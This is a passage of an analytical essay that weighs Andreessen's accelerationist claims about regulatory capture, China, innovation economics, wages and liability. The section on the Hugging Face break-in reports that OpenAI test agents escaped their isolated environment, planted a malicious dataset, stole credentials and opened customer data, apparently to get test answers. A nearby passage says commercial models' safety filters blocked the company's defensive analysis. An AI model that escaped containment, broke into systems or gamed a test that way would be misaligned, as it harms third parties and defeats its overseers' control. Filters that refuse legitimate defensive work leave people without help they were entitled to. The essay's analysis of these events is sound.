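Yandle, an economist, went to work for the US government in 1976, hoping to teach regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew it, and that the companies they regulated sometimes wanted to keep expensive rules. In 1983 he explained this with the distinction between Baptists and bootleggers that Andreessen later borrowed. His example was laws that closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass such laws, and the bootleggers, who had no legal competition on Sundays, had money to help the politicians get elected.

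Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), added that the details of a law show who expects to profit. A bootlegger, for example, wants to ban Sunday sales but would never support a ban on Sunday drinking. Yandle's best example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power station to install costly equipment to remove sulphur, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. This pleased environmental groups. It also pleased producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because stations no longer had much reason to buy cleaner coal from the west. His warning signs include stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, exemptions for existing businesses, and rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result.

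Andreessen applied the theory to AI in June 2023, a few weeks after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested to the Senate that the government should license powerful models. He said on a podcast the next month that big companies "want a government-protected cartel", Fortune (2023) reported. The suspicion was reasonable, since licensing keeps out newcomers more obviously than other kinds of regulation, and a company that is already ahead might well want it. By 2025, however, Altman was telling the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

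The historical example in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to prevent another banking crisis. Andreessen says the big banks took it over and are now much larger. McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, adds in *The Precautionary Empire* (2025) that more than a thousand small banks have closed since.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The United States had about 14,500 commercial banks in 1984 and 6,500 in 2010, so small banks were disappearing at least as fast before the law. Some of the largest banks also grew by buying failing rivals in 2008. Hardly any new banks have opened since 2010, which may partly reflect regulation, but Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich of the Federal Reserve estimated that low interest rates and a weak economy explained at least three-quarters of the fall in openings.

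The GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, is a better example. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside companies that websites use for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Soon after the law took effect, websites were using about 15 percent fewer of these companies, and the market had become about 17 percent more concentrated, with Google gaining share. This can happen without a conspiracy, because a fixed cost weighs more on small companies. A rule that costs every company $1 million a year takes a tenth of revenue from a company that earns $10 million and a ten-thousandth from one that earns $10 billion.

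### Little Tech and two state laws

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) made this argument the basis of their firm's politics. "Little Tech" is their name for start-ups. They contend that successful companies use their influence to build "a wall of laws and regulations" that keeps out new competitors, and they call bad government policy the greatest threat start-ups face. They promise to support or oppose politicians on this issue alone.

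McCune applies the argument to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and to New York's RAISE Act. He says a company with five employees shouldn't have to meet standards meant for trillion-dollar companies. That principle is fair, and the thresholds in the laws show whether legislators followed it.

California passed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that June, but the governor negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law before signing it in December. Both laws concern "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

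| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | more than 10²⁶ operations | more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Annual revenue at which the full duties begin | $500 million | $500 million |
| Time to report a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
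| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Both laws mainly require large developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to follow it. California counts a single incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither law requires permission to train or release a model. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. It gives smaller companies that train frontier models lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about each model, and exempts them from the fines.

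A company with five employees will not cross these thresholds by accident. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10²⁶ operations take one chip about 70 million hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $140 million. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model stays far below the thresholds. Even a start-up with enough investment to train its own frontier model avoids the full duties until its revenue reaches $500 million a year. If compliance then took ten people, at a total cost of $3 million a year, it would use 0.6 percent of revenue.

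By Yandle's test, SB 53 therefore doesn't look like a bootlegger's law. It is stricter with established companies than with new ones, doesn't favour incumbents by exempting existing models, and lets each developer choose its own methods. The lobbying doesn't fit a cartel very well either. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Anthropic supported SB 53, and a sceptic can point out that Anthropic already published a safety plan, so the law would add little to its work while making its rivals publish one too. But those rivals are mostly other large companies, not the newcomers a cartel would try to keep out.

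McCune's objections have more force against the earlier texts. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, regardless of their revenue, and forbade them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It could have applied to a well-funded start-up with no sales. But McCune goes too far in describing SB 1047 as a ban on open source. The bill let developers publish their models, although fear of liability might have stopped some from doing so.

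Thresholds can also become outdated. As chips improve, 10²⁶ operations will cost less and more companies will reach that number, which is why SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend changes every year. Little Tech's complaint is more persuasive when applied to other laws. McCune counts more than a thousand AI bills in Congress and the states. Many of them regulate uses such as hiring and lending, where small companies take part. Fifty slightly different sets of paperwork would hurt a start-up much more than Google. Whether Congress should override the states is now a major political fight, but even a company that wants one national rule has to decide what that rule should contain.

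### Investors who want rules

Investors can be bootleggers too. In the same essay McCune praises the GENIUS Act of 2025, a federal law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value such as one dollar. The act requires issuers to get official approval and hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of tokens. McCune wants Congress to pass further rules for trading digital assets, because he argues that a strong legal framework would "weed out bad actors" and let honest companies compete. Andreessen Horowitz has put billions into cryptocurrency companies, which stand to gain if the public trusts their products.

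This is the alliance that Yandle described, in which a rule draws support both for its public benefit and for the private profit it brings. There is nothing shameful about that, and stablecoin holders are probably safer with the law. But it also shows that the firm accepts licensing and advance requirements when it thinks they help an industry grow. Supporters of AI rules could use McCune's sentence about bad actors unchanged.

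A campaign to remove rules can be another such alliance. People who sincerely believe in free enterprise can provide the moral case, and investors who expect to profit can provide the money. Dudley (2018), in *Bootleggers & Baptists*, draws on her years in government to argue that the pattern is universal and that only the winning moral argument changes from one administration to the next. None of this shows that the supporters of deregulation are wrong. A law with greedy supporters may still save lives, as Sunday closing may have done.

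### How far behind is China?

Andreessen calls Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all. He argues that China's Communist Party sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to export that system to other countries. He proposes Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose". In his manifesto, he also argues that technologically weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals.

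The fear of China leading in AI is reasonable, since its government uses AI for surveillance and censorship. But the argument against American restraint holds only if China is also close enough to overtake the United States, and if restraint would shrink the American lead by more than its benefits justify.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American. By its index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. CAISI put DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had tested at the time, about eight months behind. In July 2026, CAISI (2026) judged that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had probably been the world's best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at its release, but was still behind the best American models.

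Other reports make China look close to catching up. Stanford's AI Index found a gap of only 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global (2026), and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3 percent in October. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that when Kimi K3 appeared in July, it beat two leading American models at building the visible parts of websites. These results are compatible with a lag of several months, because a small gap on one test doesn't show how large the gap would be on a harder one. The British and American institutes found Kimi K3 far behind at the hardest attacks on computer systems.

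America's lead could grow or shrink. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American leaders with dozens of strong Chinese laboratories. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that China's lag may grow to as much as nine months, partly because American companies are cracking down on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. If Chinese laboratories learn partly from American models, faster American progress also speeds up China, and China would gain less ground from an American slowdown than its lag suggests.

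China is much further behind in chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's total. Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly 25 times smaller than Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect it to stay about four years behind until 2030.

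One Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, illustrates the difference. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI published in November, estimates that the site has computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 36,000 and 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted cooling units in satellite photographs to estimate how much electricity the computers in each building could use, and used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. Their central estimate is about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, and the top of their range is about 12 percent. Horinger is one of China's largest AI sites, although two others may be slightly larger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026)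 projects that it will not reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s until early 2028.

China has plenty of electricity and excellent engineers, but it lacks chips, largely because the United States and its allies restrict sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that if America sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. So a government restriction on technology is one of the main things protecting the American lead. China's chip shortage also weakens Andreessen's claim that AI can't be controlled because it is only "math and code", since China has the same access to mathematics as other countries and is still held back by a lack of chips.

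The strength of the China argument against a proposal depends on how much of the American lead, about seven months, the proposal would use up. The argument is strong against a long pause by one country, because the United States could lose most of its lead if it stopped training new models for six months and China carried on. It is very weak against SB 53, because no company needs seven months to publish a safety plan. The argument also conflicts with Andreessen's demand that governments put no barriers in the way of open-source AI, since Chinese companies can download an openly published American model on the day it appears. He could reply that if Americans published nothing, the rest of the world would build on Chinese models instead.

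### China's own rules

China regulates AI. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard, they should check that the model refuses at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated text, images and sound. No American law requires anything like this before a chatbot goes on sale, yet China's laboratories have kept within months of the leaders.

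China's rules show that its government will let some things delay its companies. It accepts delay when it sees a threat to its own power, and an AI that escaped human control would be such a threat. This doesn't prove that safety rules are harmless, because China's are mainly about political control and exempt research and internal company use, so they slow a model's release more than its development. They also don't prevent every danger, as Kimi K3's help with computer attacks showed.

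### Why a race can hurt both sides

People worried about catastrophe reply that racing makes AI more dangerous for everyone, including the winner. In a 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, each team can go faster by taking less care, and the danger grows as the teams become more hostile to one another.

An example with invented numbers shows why rivals may hurry even when hurrying harms them both. Two countries each value winning the race at 100, losing it at 20 and a global disaster at 0. If they move at the same speed, they have equal chances of winning. If both are careful, the risk of disaster is 4 percent. If only one hurries, it is sure to win unless disaster strikes, and the risk is 12 percent. If both hurry, the risk is 20 percent.

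| | China is careful | China hurries |
|---|---|---|
| America is careful | 57.6 each | America 17.6, China 88 |
| America hurries | America 88, China 17.6 | 48 each |

America does better by hurrying whatever China does, and China is in the same position. So both hurry, and each gets 48 instead of the 57.6 it could have had if neither hurried. This is why "We win, they lose" is poor advice if the other side follows it too. It also explains why one country can't easily escape the race by acting alone, which is the sound part of Andreessen's argument.

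The result depends on how bad each government thinks disaster would be. With the numbers above, losing is nearly as bad as disaster. If disaster instead counts as −500, each country does better by being careful even when the other hurries, because reducing the chance of disaster matters more than winning. A government that shares Andreessen's view that AI can't kill everyone will race, and one that takes the danger seriously may not. The argument from China therefore can't settle whether AI is dangerous, because its conclusion depends on whether it is.

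Governments can also race because they misjudge their rivals. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States had. Satellites later helped each country check that the other was keeping to its arms agreements.

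Inspectors could use the Horinger study's methods in the same way, since a large data centre is hard to hide. But the study's range of 36,000 to 141,000 chips is far too wide to prove that a country is keeping to a limit, and cooling units don't show whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. An agreement to slow down would need inspectors inside the buildings, or chips that report how their owners use them. Neither government has accepted either measure. Until they do, a large American lead has one advantage even for advocates of restraint, since the United States could take more time over safety without falling behind.

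## Who gains from AI and who bears its risks

Even if the United States keeps its lead over China in AI, a few companies could get most of the benefit while everyone shares the danger. Andreessen responds in his manifesto that, according to Nordhaus, the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of the value it creates. He concludes that innovation in a market system is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

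### Nordhaus's 2.2 percent

William Nordhaus published the estimate in 2004, in "Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy". He defined innovators' profits as what firms earn above the normal return on their capital because they have found a better or cheaper way to do something. He compared these profits with the value of all productivity growth in American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001. If innovators had kept most of that value, profits should have jumped whenever productivity grew quickly. They rose only a little, because competition made firms pass most of the savings on to customers.

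Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 7 percent of an innovation's value at first, and that rivals reduce this share by about 20 percent a year. Suppose a new process saves $100 a year forever. Its inventor keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third, and customers get the rest. If a dollar next year is worth 9 percent less than a dollar now, the inventor's profits are worth about $24 today and the whole saving about $1,100, so the inventor keeps 2.2 percent of the value.

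The result doesn't depend much on how fast rivals catch up. If they took twice as long, the inventor would still keep only 3.3 percent. Nordhaus used the result to explain why investors had paid too much for internet shares in the 1990s. He called their mistake the "alchemist fallacy", after an alchemist who learns to turn lead into gold and expects to sell the gold at the old price. Andreessen calls AI "our alchemy", and if the comparison holds, his investors may also be expecting too much.

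### What the ratio leaves out

The figure is an average for a whole economy, and some innovators do far better. On the same assumptions, a company that at first keeps half the value it creates, and whose share shrinks by only 5 percent a year, ends up with 32 percent of the total. That might describe a patented drug, or a social network that people can't leave without losing touch with their friends. Nordhaus's data also stop in 2001, before Facebook existed. AI companies could keep a small share or a large one. Chinese companies give away models that trail the leading ones by months, which should keep profits down, but a company whose AI speeds up its own research might pull away from its rivals.

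Nordhaus's estimate of the value innovators created also includes all productivity growth, some of which came from government research, universities and workers getting better at their jobs. Innovators' share would be larger if he had counted only the value that innovating firms added. It would be larger still if he had also counted the salaries and share options of engineers, who create technology too, as innovators' gains.

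The most serious omission in Nordhaus's method is harm. Productivity statistics count the fuel and cars that leaded petrol made possible, but they don't subtract the damage to children's brains. A product could therefore appear to benefit the public by this method while doing more harm than good. Nordhaus would be unlikely to deny this, since he has spent much of his career studying the uncounted harm from carbon emissions.

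The ratio also doesn't show who gets the other 98 percent. Suppose a program that does routine bookkeeping saves the firms in a city $10 million a year and earns its maker $200,000. A hundred bookkeepers lose their jobs and find others that pay $30,000 a year less. Together, the firms, the maker and the bookkeepers are $7.2 million a year better off, and the firms, who are the program's customers, gain fifty times as much as the maker. But the bookkeepers lose $3 million a year, and the firms' owners may keep much of what the firms save. Even when prices fall, people save in proportion to what they spend, so the biggest spenders gain the most.

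Andreessen is right that inventors usually receive much less than the value they create, and this is a good reply to people who think that technology companies' profits measure what everyone else has lost. It is a weaker argument for leaving companies alone, because innovators who capture so little of the benefit will innovate too little, which is the usual economic case for governments to pay for research.

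### Comparative advantage

Most people live on wages rather than shares, so what they gain from AI depends largely on their pay. The first of Andreessen's two reasons for optimism is comparative advantage, David Ricardo's idea that even somebody who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. Andreessen says that in a free market it "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology".

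Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 10 reports or cook 20 meals, while a person can write 1 report or cook 10 meals. Each meal the machine cooks means giving up half a report, while each meal the person cooks means giving up only a tenth of a report. If the machine's owner and the person trade at three-tenths of a report per meal, the owner can have the machine write 10 reports and trade 6 of them for 20 meals. The owner then has the same 20 meals the machine could have cooked in that hour, plus 4 reports. The person earns 3 reports for an hour of cooking, instead of the 1 they could have written. Both gain, even though the machine is better at both tasks.

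This works because the machine's time is scarce. Now suppose anyone can rent another machine for $30 an hour. A machine-cooked meal costs $1.50 in machine time, so a person who cooks ten an hour can't earn more than $15. If the rent falls to $2, a meal costs 10 cents and the person earns at most $1 an hour. Comparative advantage still holds, and people should still cook and leave the reports to machines. Ricardo's principle guarantees that people could do something useful, but it doesn't guarantee any minimum pay for doing it.

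Andreessen would reply that if meals cost 10 cents, a dollar buys a lot, and he expects machines to make all physical goods as cheap as pencils. He is right about things that machines can produce without limit. But machines can't make more land, and they need land and energy themselves. If the cook's room costs $30 a day because somebody would pay that much to put a data centre on the site, she can't live on $8 a day however cheap her food is. Something similar happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. There were still jobs a horse could do, but in most of them its work was no longer worth what it cost to keep the horse.

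Unlike horses, people can own things and vote. In such an economy, people who owned shares in the machines would be rich, and a government could tax them to support everyone else. The manifesto endorses welfare for the vulnerable but rejects a universal basic income, arguing that it would turn people into "zoo animals". That objection is easier to accept if wages stay high, but whether they will is the point in dispute.

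### Marginal productivity and the Industrial Revolution

Andreessen's second reason is that markets set wages by marginal productivity, which is how much one more worker adds to output. He infers that technology raises wages because it raises productivity, and he says 300 years of history prove it. But technology often raises average rather than marginal productivity. Suppose a bakery's four bakers make 400 loaves a day, and a new automatic oven lets one baker make 500 alone. Output per baker rises fivefold, but a second baker would now add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to pay for one.

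Usually the other three find work elsewhere, because customers who pay less for bread spend the savings on things other people make. Whether the new jobs pay as well depends on whether technology also creates work that needs people. *Power and Progress* (2023), by the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, argues that machines that only replace workers can leave wages flat for generations, and that wages rise widely when technology creates new tasks and workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains.

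Acemoglu and Johnson's central example is Britain. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Children worked long hours in the mills, and people in the new industrial cities died young. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the change partly to railways and other industries that needed many new kinds of worker, and partly to trade unions, factory laws and the extension of the vote. They also cite America, where the cotton gin of 1793 made cotton growers much more productive and led them to enslave many more people.

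Their critics have several good replies. Gregory Clark's figures show British wages rising faster in the early decades than Allen's do. Long wars with France and bad harvests, not spinning machines, made food expensive. Britain's population was also growing very quickly, which in earlier centuries would have driven wages down, so the new technology may have kept them from falling. It is also hard to know in advance whether an invention will replace workers or create tasks for them, so Acemoglu and Johnson's advice to steer technology towards the second kind is difficult to follow.

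These replies weaken the claim that machines held wages down. Andreessen's history still has a problem, because it depends on wages reliably following productivity. Wages did follow productivity over a period of 120 years, but a child who started work in a cotton mill in 1780 probably died before they caught up.

### Young workers since ChatGPT

*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses a model, applied to firms in 41 countries, to separate two ways AI can affect a firm's demand for workers. AI can make the whole firm more productive, so that it expands and needs more workers of every kind. It can also take over the tasks of some kinds of worker and not others. A firm might therefore hire more people in total but fewer beginners.

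The best-known American evidence suggests that beginners are the workers most at risk. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from ADP, the country's largest payroll company. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to other jobs, after accounting for changes that affected each firm as a whole. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in jobs where AI does the work instead of helping with it, and firms employed fewer people rather than cutting pay. Smith (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, reports that the August 2026 revision of the study put the gap at 19 percent.

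Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which could produce a similar pattern. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues got the same result when they excluded those companies and again when they excluded jobs that people can do from home. That makes AI a likely cause, though their method can't prove it.

Other researchers have looked for the damage and not found it. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined the government's household survey for June, July and August 2026. Unemployment among new graduates was no higher than in earlier summers, and had not risen significantly compared with older graduates or with young people who hadn't been to college. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job, but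 this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. The Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who can't get a programming job and sells insurance instead widens the gap in the payroll records but isn't unemployed. French evidence published in October 2026 fits this reading. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that since late 2022 firms had cut permanent hiring of young people most in the occupations where AI can do or assist with the tasks. Fewer workers were leaving their jobs too, and firms that used AI heavily employed about as many people in total as other firms.

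So far, Andreessen is right about the number of jobs, and anyone who predicted mass unemployment by now was wrong. But the adjustment seems to be hurting people at the start of their careers. If firms stop training beginners, they may run short of experienced workers in ten years, unless AI can do that work by then. None of these studies covers the case where machines become cheap enough to do nearly everything, which hasn't happened yet.

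### When a company can't pay for the damage

Nordhaus's inventor has too little reason to innovate because most of the benefit goes to other people, and a company that can cause a catastrophe similarly has too little reason to be careful, since other people would bear most of the loss. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares.

Suppose a company worth $10 billion can launch an AI system that will earn it $2 billion. The system has a 1 percent chance of instead causing a disaster that costs other people $500 billion. A $500 million precaution would cut that chance to 0.1 percent.

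| Choice | Average result for the company | Average result for everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Launch without the precaution | gains $1.88 billion | lose $3.02 billion |
| Launch with the precaution | gains $1.49 billion | gain $1.00 billion |
| Don't launch | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the company has a 99 percent chance of earning $2 billion and a 1 percent chance of losing the $10 billion it owns. Society as a whole has the same chance of gaining $2 billion, but a 1 percent chance of losing $500 billion. The company makes more by skipping the precaution, even if the courts work perfectly and make it pay all it has. Its managers needn't be wicked to skip it, and a more careful rival might lose investors to the company.

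Andreessen could fairly object that the table leaves out what users gain. If the company's $2 billion were only 2 percent of the system's value, users would gain $98 billion, and launching without the precaution would be much better than not launching. Launching with it would be better still, by nearly $5 billion. Limited liability is therefore a reason to make companies take precautions, but only sometimes a reason to stop them from launching. And if the precaution delayed the launch by a year, users could easily lose more than $5 billion.

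Companies have other reasons to be careful, since they want to protect their reputations and a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill their executives too. But an executive who accepts that risk could gain a fortune for himself, while eight billion other people would share the danger. Governments can make companies bear more of the risk by requiring insurance, as they do for drivers, or they can require precautions directly. Insurance works less well for disasters too large for any insurer to cover.

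### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an OpenAI test harmed a company that had no part in it. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models in what was supposed to be an isolated environment. The AI agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently to get the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to California's complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

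According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents uploaded a malicious dataset that ran their code on one of the platform's machines. From there they collected passwords and keys and moved into other parts of the network over a weekend. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, hire outside investigators and go through more than 17,000 recorded events. It later found that the agents had opened five customer datasets.

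The harm was small, but it is a clear example of an externality. OpenAI stood to gain from the test, while Hugging Face had no say in it and had to clean up. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue, but he asked OpenAI to publish complete records of what the agents had done and to give researchers $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

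A public-interest law group sued OpenAI in September, arguing that the company is responsible for what its agents do, according to Lotz (2026), *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued on 16 November. He calls OpenAI's practices a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from those practices. The state describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. An OpenAI spokesman told Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its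 safeguards.

The OpenAI hacking case is encouraging in some ways for people who prefer liability to advance rules. The victim found the intrusion quickly, the company responsible came forward, and it is rich enough to pay. Lopez (2026) accepts this in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* but points out that liability doesn't help with agents that have no owner. When Hugging Face first disclosed the attack, it didn't know whose model was behind it. If the culprit had been an anonymous user with a downloaded model, there might have been nobody to sue. The law is unsettled even for agents with owners, and Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic itself has warned of this.

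The size of the penalty is also uncertain. The state says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents in testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. One of the laws in the suit allows $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 occasions as a violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted every customer the company had misled, the total could be billions. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed larger punitive damages when conduct that did a little harm could have done more than anyone can pay for. That would give companies a reason to take care before they cause a disaster that bankrupts them.

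Accelerationists can find support in this story too. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines. A rule that kept such models from the public would have left the company worse off.

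### Consent to other people's risks

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck put this kind of harm at the centre of politics in *Risk Society* (1986), published in the year of the Chernobyl accident. He argued that industrial societies had mostly fought over how to share wealth, and that advanced societies would increasingly fight over how to share the dangers of producing it. People can't see or smell radiation, so they depend on experts to know whether they are in danger, and whoever controls the evidence has power over them. OpenAI, which counts its own incidents, is a good example.

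Beck also wrote that "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic", meaning that some dangers eventually reach even the people who profit from them. He exaggerated, since the rich can buy houses upwind, and he recognised that the poor often suffer more. AI poses both unequal and shared risks. An error in a hiring program hurts job seekers, and a noisy data centre disturbs its neighbours, some of whom have begun to vote on such projects. Powerful people can ignore these risks more easily than the risk of an AI escaping human control, which would threaten its owners along with everyone else.

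Andreessen's defence of markets relies on consent, since a willing buyer and a willing seller trade only if both expect to gain. Hugging Face was neither the buyer nor the seller. But requiring consent from everyone an activity might hurt is impractical, because a single pedestrian could then stop all driving. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests a more workable test: whether the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed to it. Driving roughly passes this test because most people both endanger others and benefit from cars, voters choose the rules, and insurance pays the injured.

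Many people who bear the risks of advanced AI have little say over them, at least for now. A handful of companies decide how much risk to take, and people in Ghana or Peru have no vote in the countries that regulate those companies. Accelerationists can reply that a government that slows AI also imposes a risk without asking, on patients who would rather have new drugs sooner. They are right, so the principle of consent can't decide between speed and delay. But it does count against letting either a company or an unelected group of safety experts make the choice alone.

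### The poor and the cost of delay

In *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025), an editorial in Science, the researcher Chinasa Okolo argues that AI should serve public values rather than private interests alone, and that its progress should be fairer, more sustainable and more accountable to voters. She presents this "public interest AI" as an inversion of accelerationism. Her proposal concerns what people build and who decides, more than how fast they build it. It addresses a weakness of markets, which give more weight to people with more money. For example, an advertiser will pay more for a slightly better advertisement than a rural clinic can pay for a program that diagnoses malaria.

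However, "public values" is a vague standard, and governments don't always serve the poor better than companies do. Okolo has also questioned the hope that AI will speed up development in poor countries. In *Balancing Global Majority AI Ambitions with Environmental Considerations* (2025), she objects that these countries already bear some of AI's harms, including exploitative labour practices.

Optimists reply that delaying AI hurts the poor most. The United States has roughly ten times as many doctors per person as sub-Saharan Africa, so a program that gives decent medical advice is worth far more in a Malawian village than in Boston. An extra dollar also helps a poor person more than a rich one. In Jones's model, people with lower incomes should accept more risk in return for growth. This is one of the best arguments accelerationists have, and many advocates of restraint live in places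 where delay would hurt them less.

But Jones assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, and new technology often takes years to reach the people who need it most. Doctors in rich countries began giving combinations of HIV drugs in 1996, and deaths there soon fell sharply. The drugs cost more than $10,000 a year per patient, so hardly anyone in Africa could get them. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a combination for $350 a year, and wealthy governments later paid for millions of people's treatment, but millions had died in the meantime. If scientists had found the drugs a year earlier, the poor might have got them earlier too, but cheap copies and public money could have got the drugs to them several years sooner.

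How much restraining AI would hurt the poor also depends on the restriction. A testing rule for the most powerful new models would leave a clinic in Malawi free to use existing ones, but a long halt to all AI development would deprive the clinic of better and cheaper systems.

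## Calling opponents of AI development the enemy

Researchers could check whether a testing rule had hurt a clinic in Malawi by comparing the clinic with similar ones elsewhere. Andreessen's last premise, that the ideas behind restraint are an enemy, is harder to check because "enemy" can mean several things.

### Four charges

Suppose an engineer tells a town council to close its bridge because it may collapse. Someone who disagrees could say that her calculations are wrong, or that closing the bridge would do harm because ambulances cross it. He could accuse her of bad motives, since she owns the ferry. Or he could call her an enemy of the town, whom the residents need to defeat rather than answer.

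These charges require different evidence. Another engineer can check the calculations, and the hospital knows how many ambulances cross. Public records will show who owns the ferry, though not whether that is why she spoke up. To show that she is an enemy, her accuser would need evidence that she means to hurt the town, or doesn't care if she does. He also can't infer one charge from another, because her motives don't determine whether her calculations are correct.

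### Andreessen's enemies

Andreessen makes the charges of falsehood and harm. In the part of his manifesto headed "The Enemy", he calls the ideas he opposes "zombie ideas" that were disastrous in the past and still are. But he seems to disown the other two charges when he writes that "our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He promises to explain to the people "captured" by these ideas that the future is bright, and he invites them to join him. His tone toward these potential converts is much friendlier than the heading.

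Andreessen says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but he doesn't keep to that distinction. In the next sentence he describes a "mass demoralization campaign", which people must be running, that has gone on for six decades "against technology and against life". The manifesto begins "We are being lied to", which accuses someone of knowingly saying false things. Andreessen also claims that "our elites" want "more suffering and death", and that delaying AI amounts to murder. Most people would call anyone who wanted that, or who was guilty of murder, a bad person.

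Andreessen gives no evidence of a campaign, and the history of the ideas doesn't suggest one. He says many of them derive from Communism, but West German officials developed the precautionary principle, and the Club of Rome, which commissioned *The Limits to Growth* (1972), was the project of Aurelio Peccei, an executive at Fiat and Olivetti. Banks and insurers practise "risk management", which is also on his list of enemies, to stay in business. The list also includes monopolies, cartels and corruption, which most of his critics dislike as much as he does.

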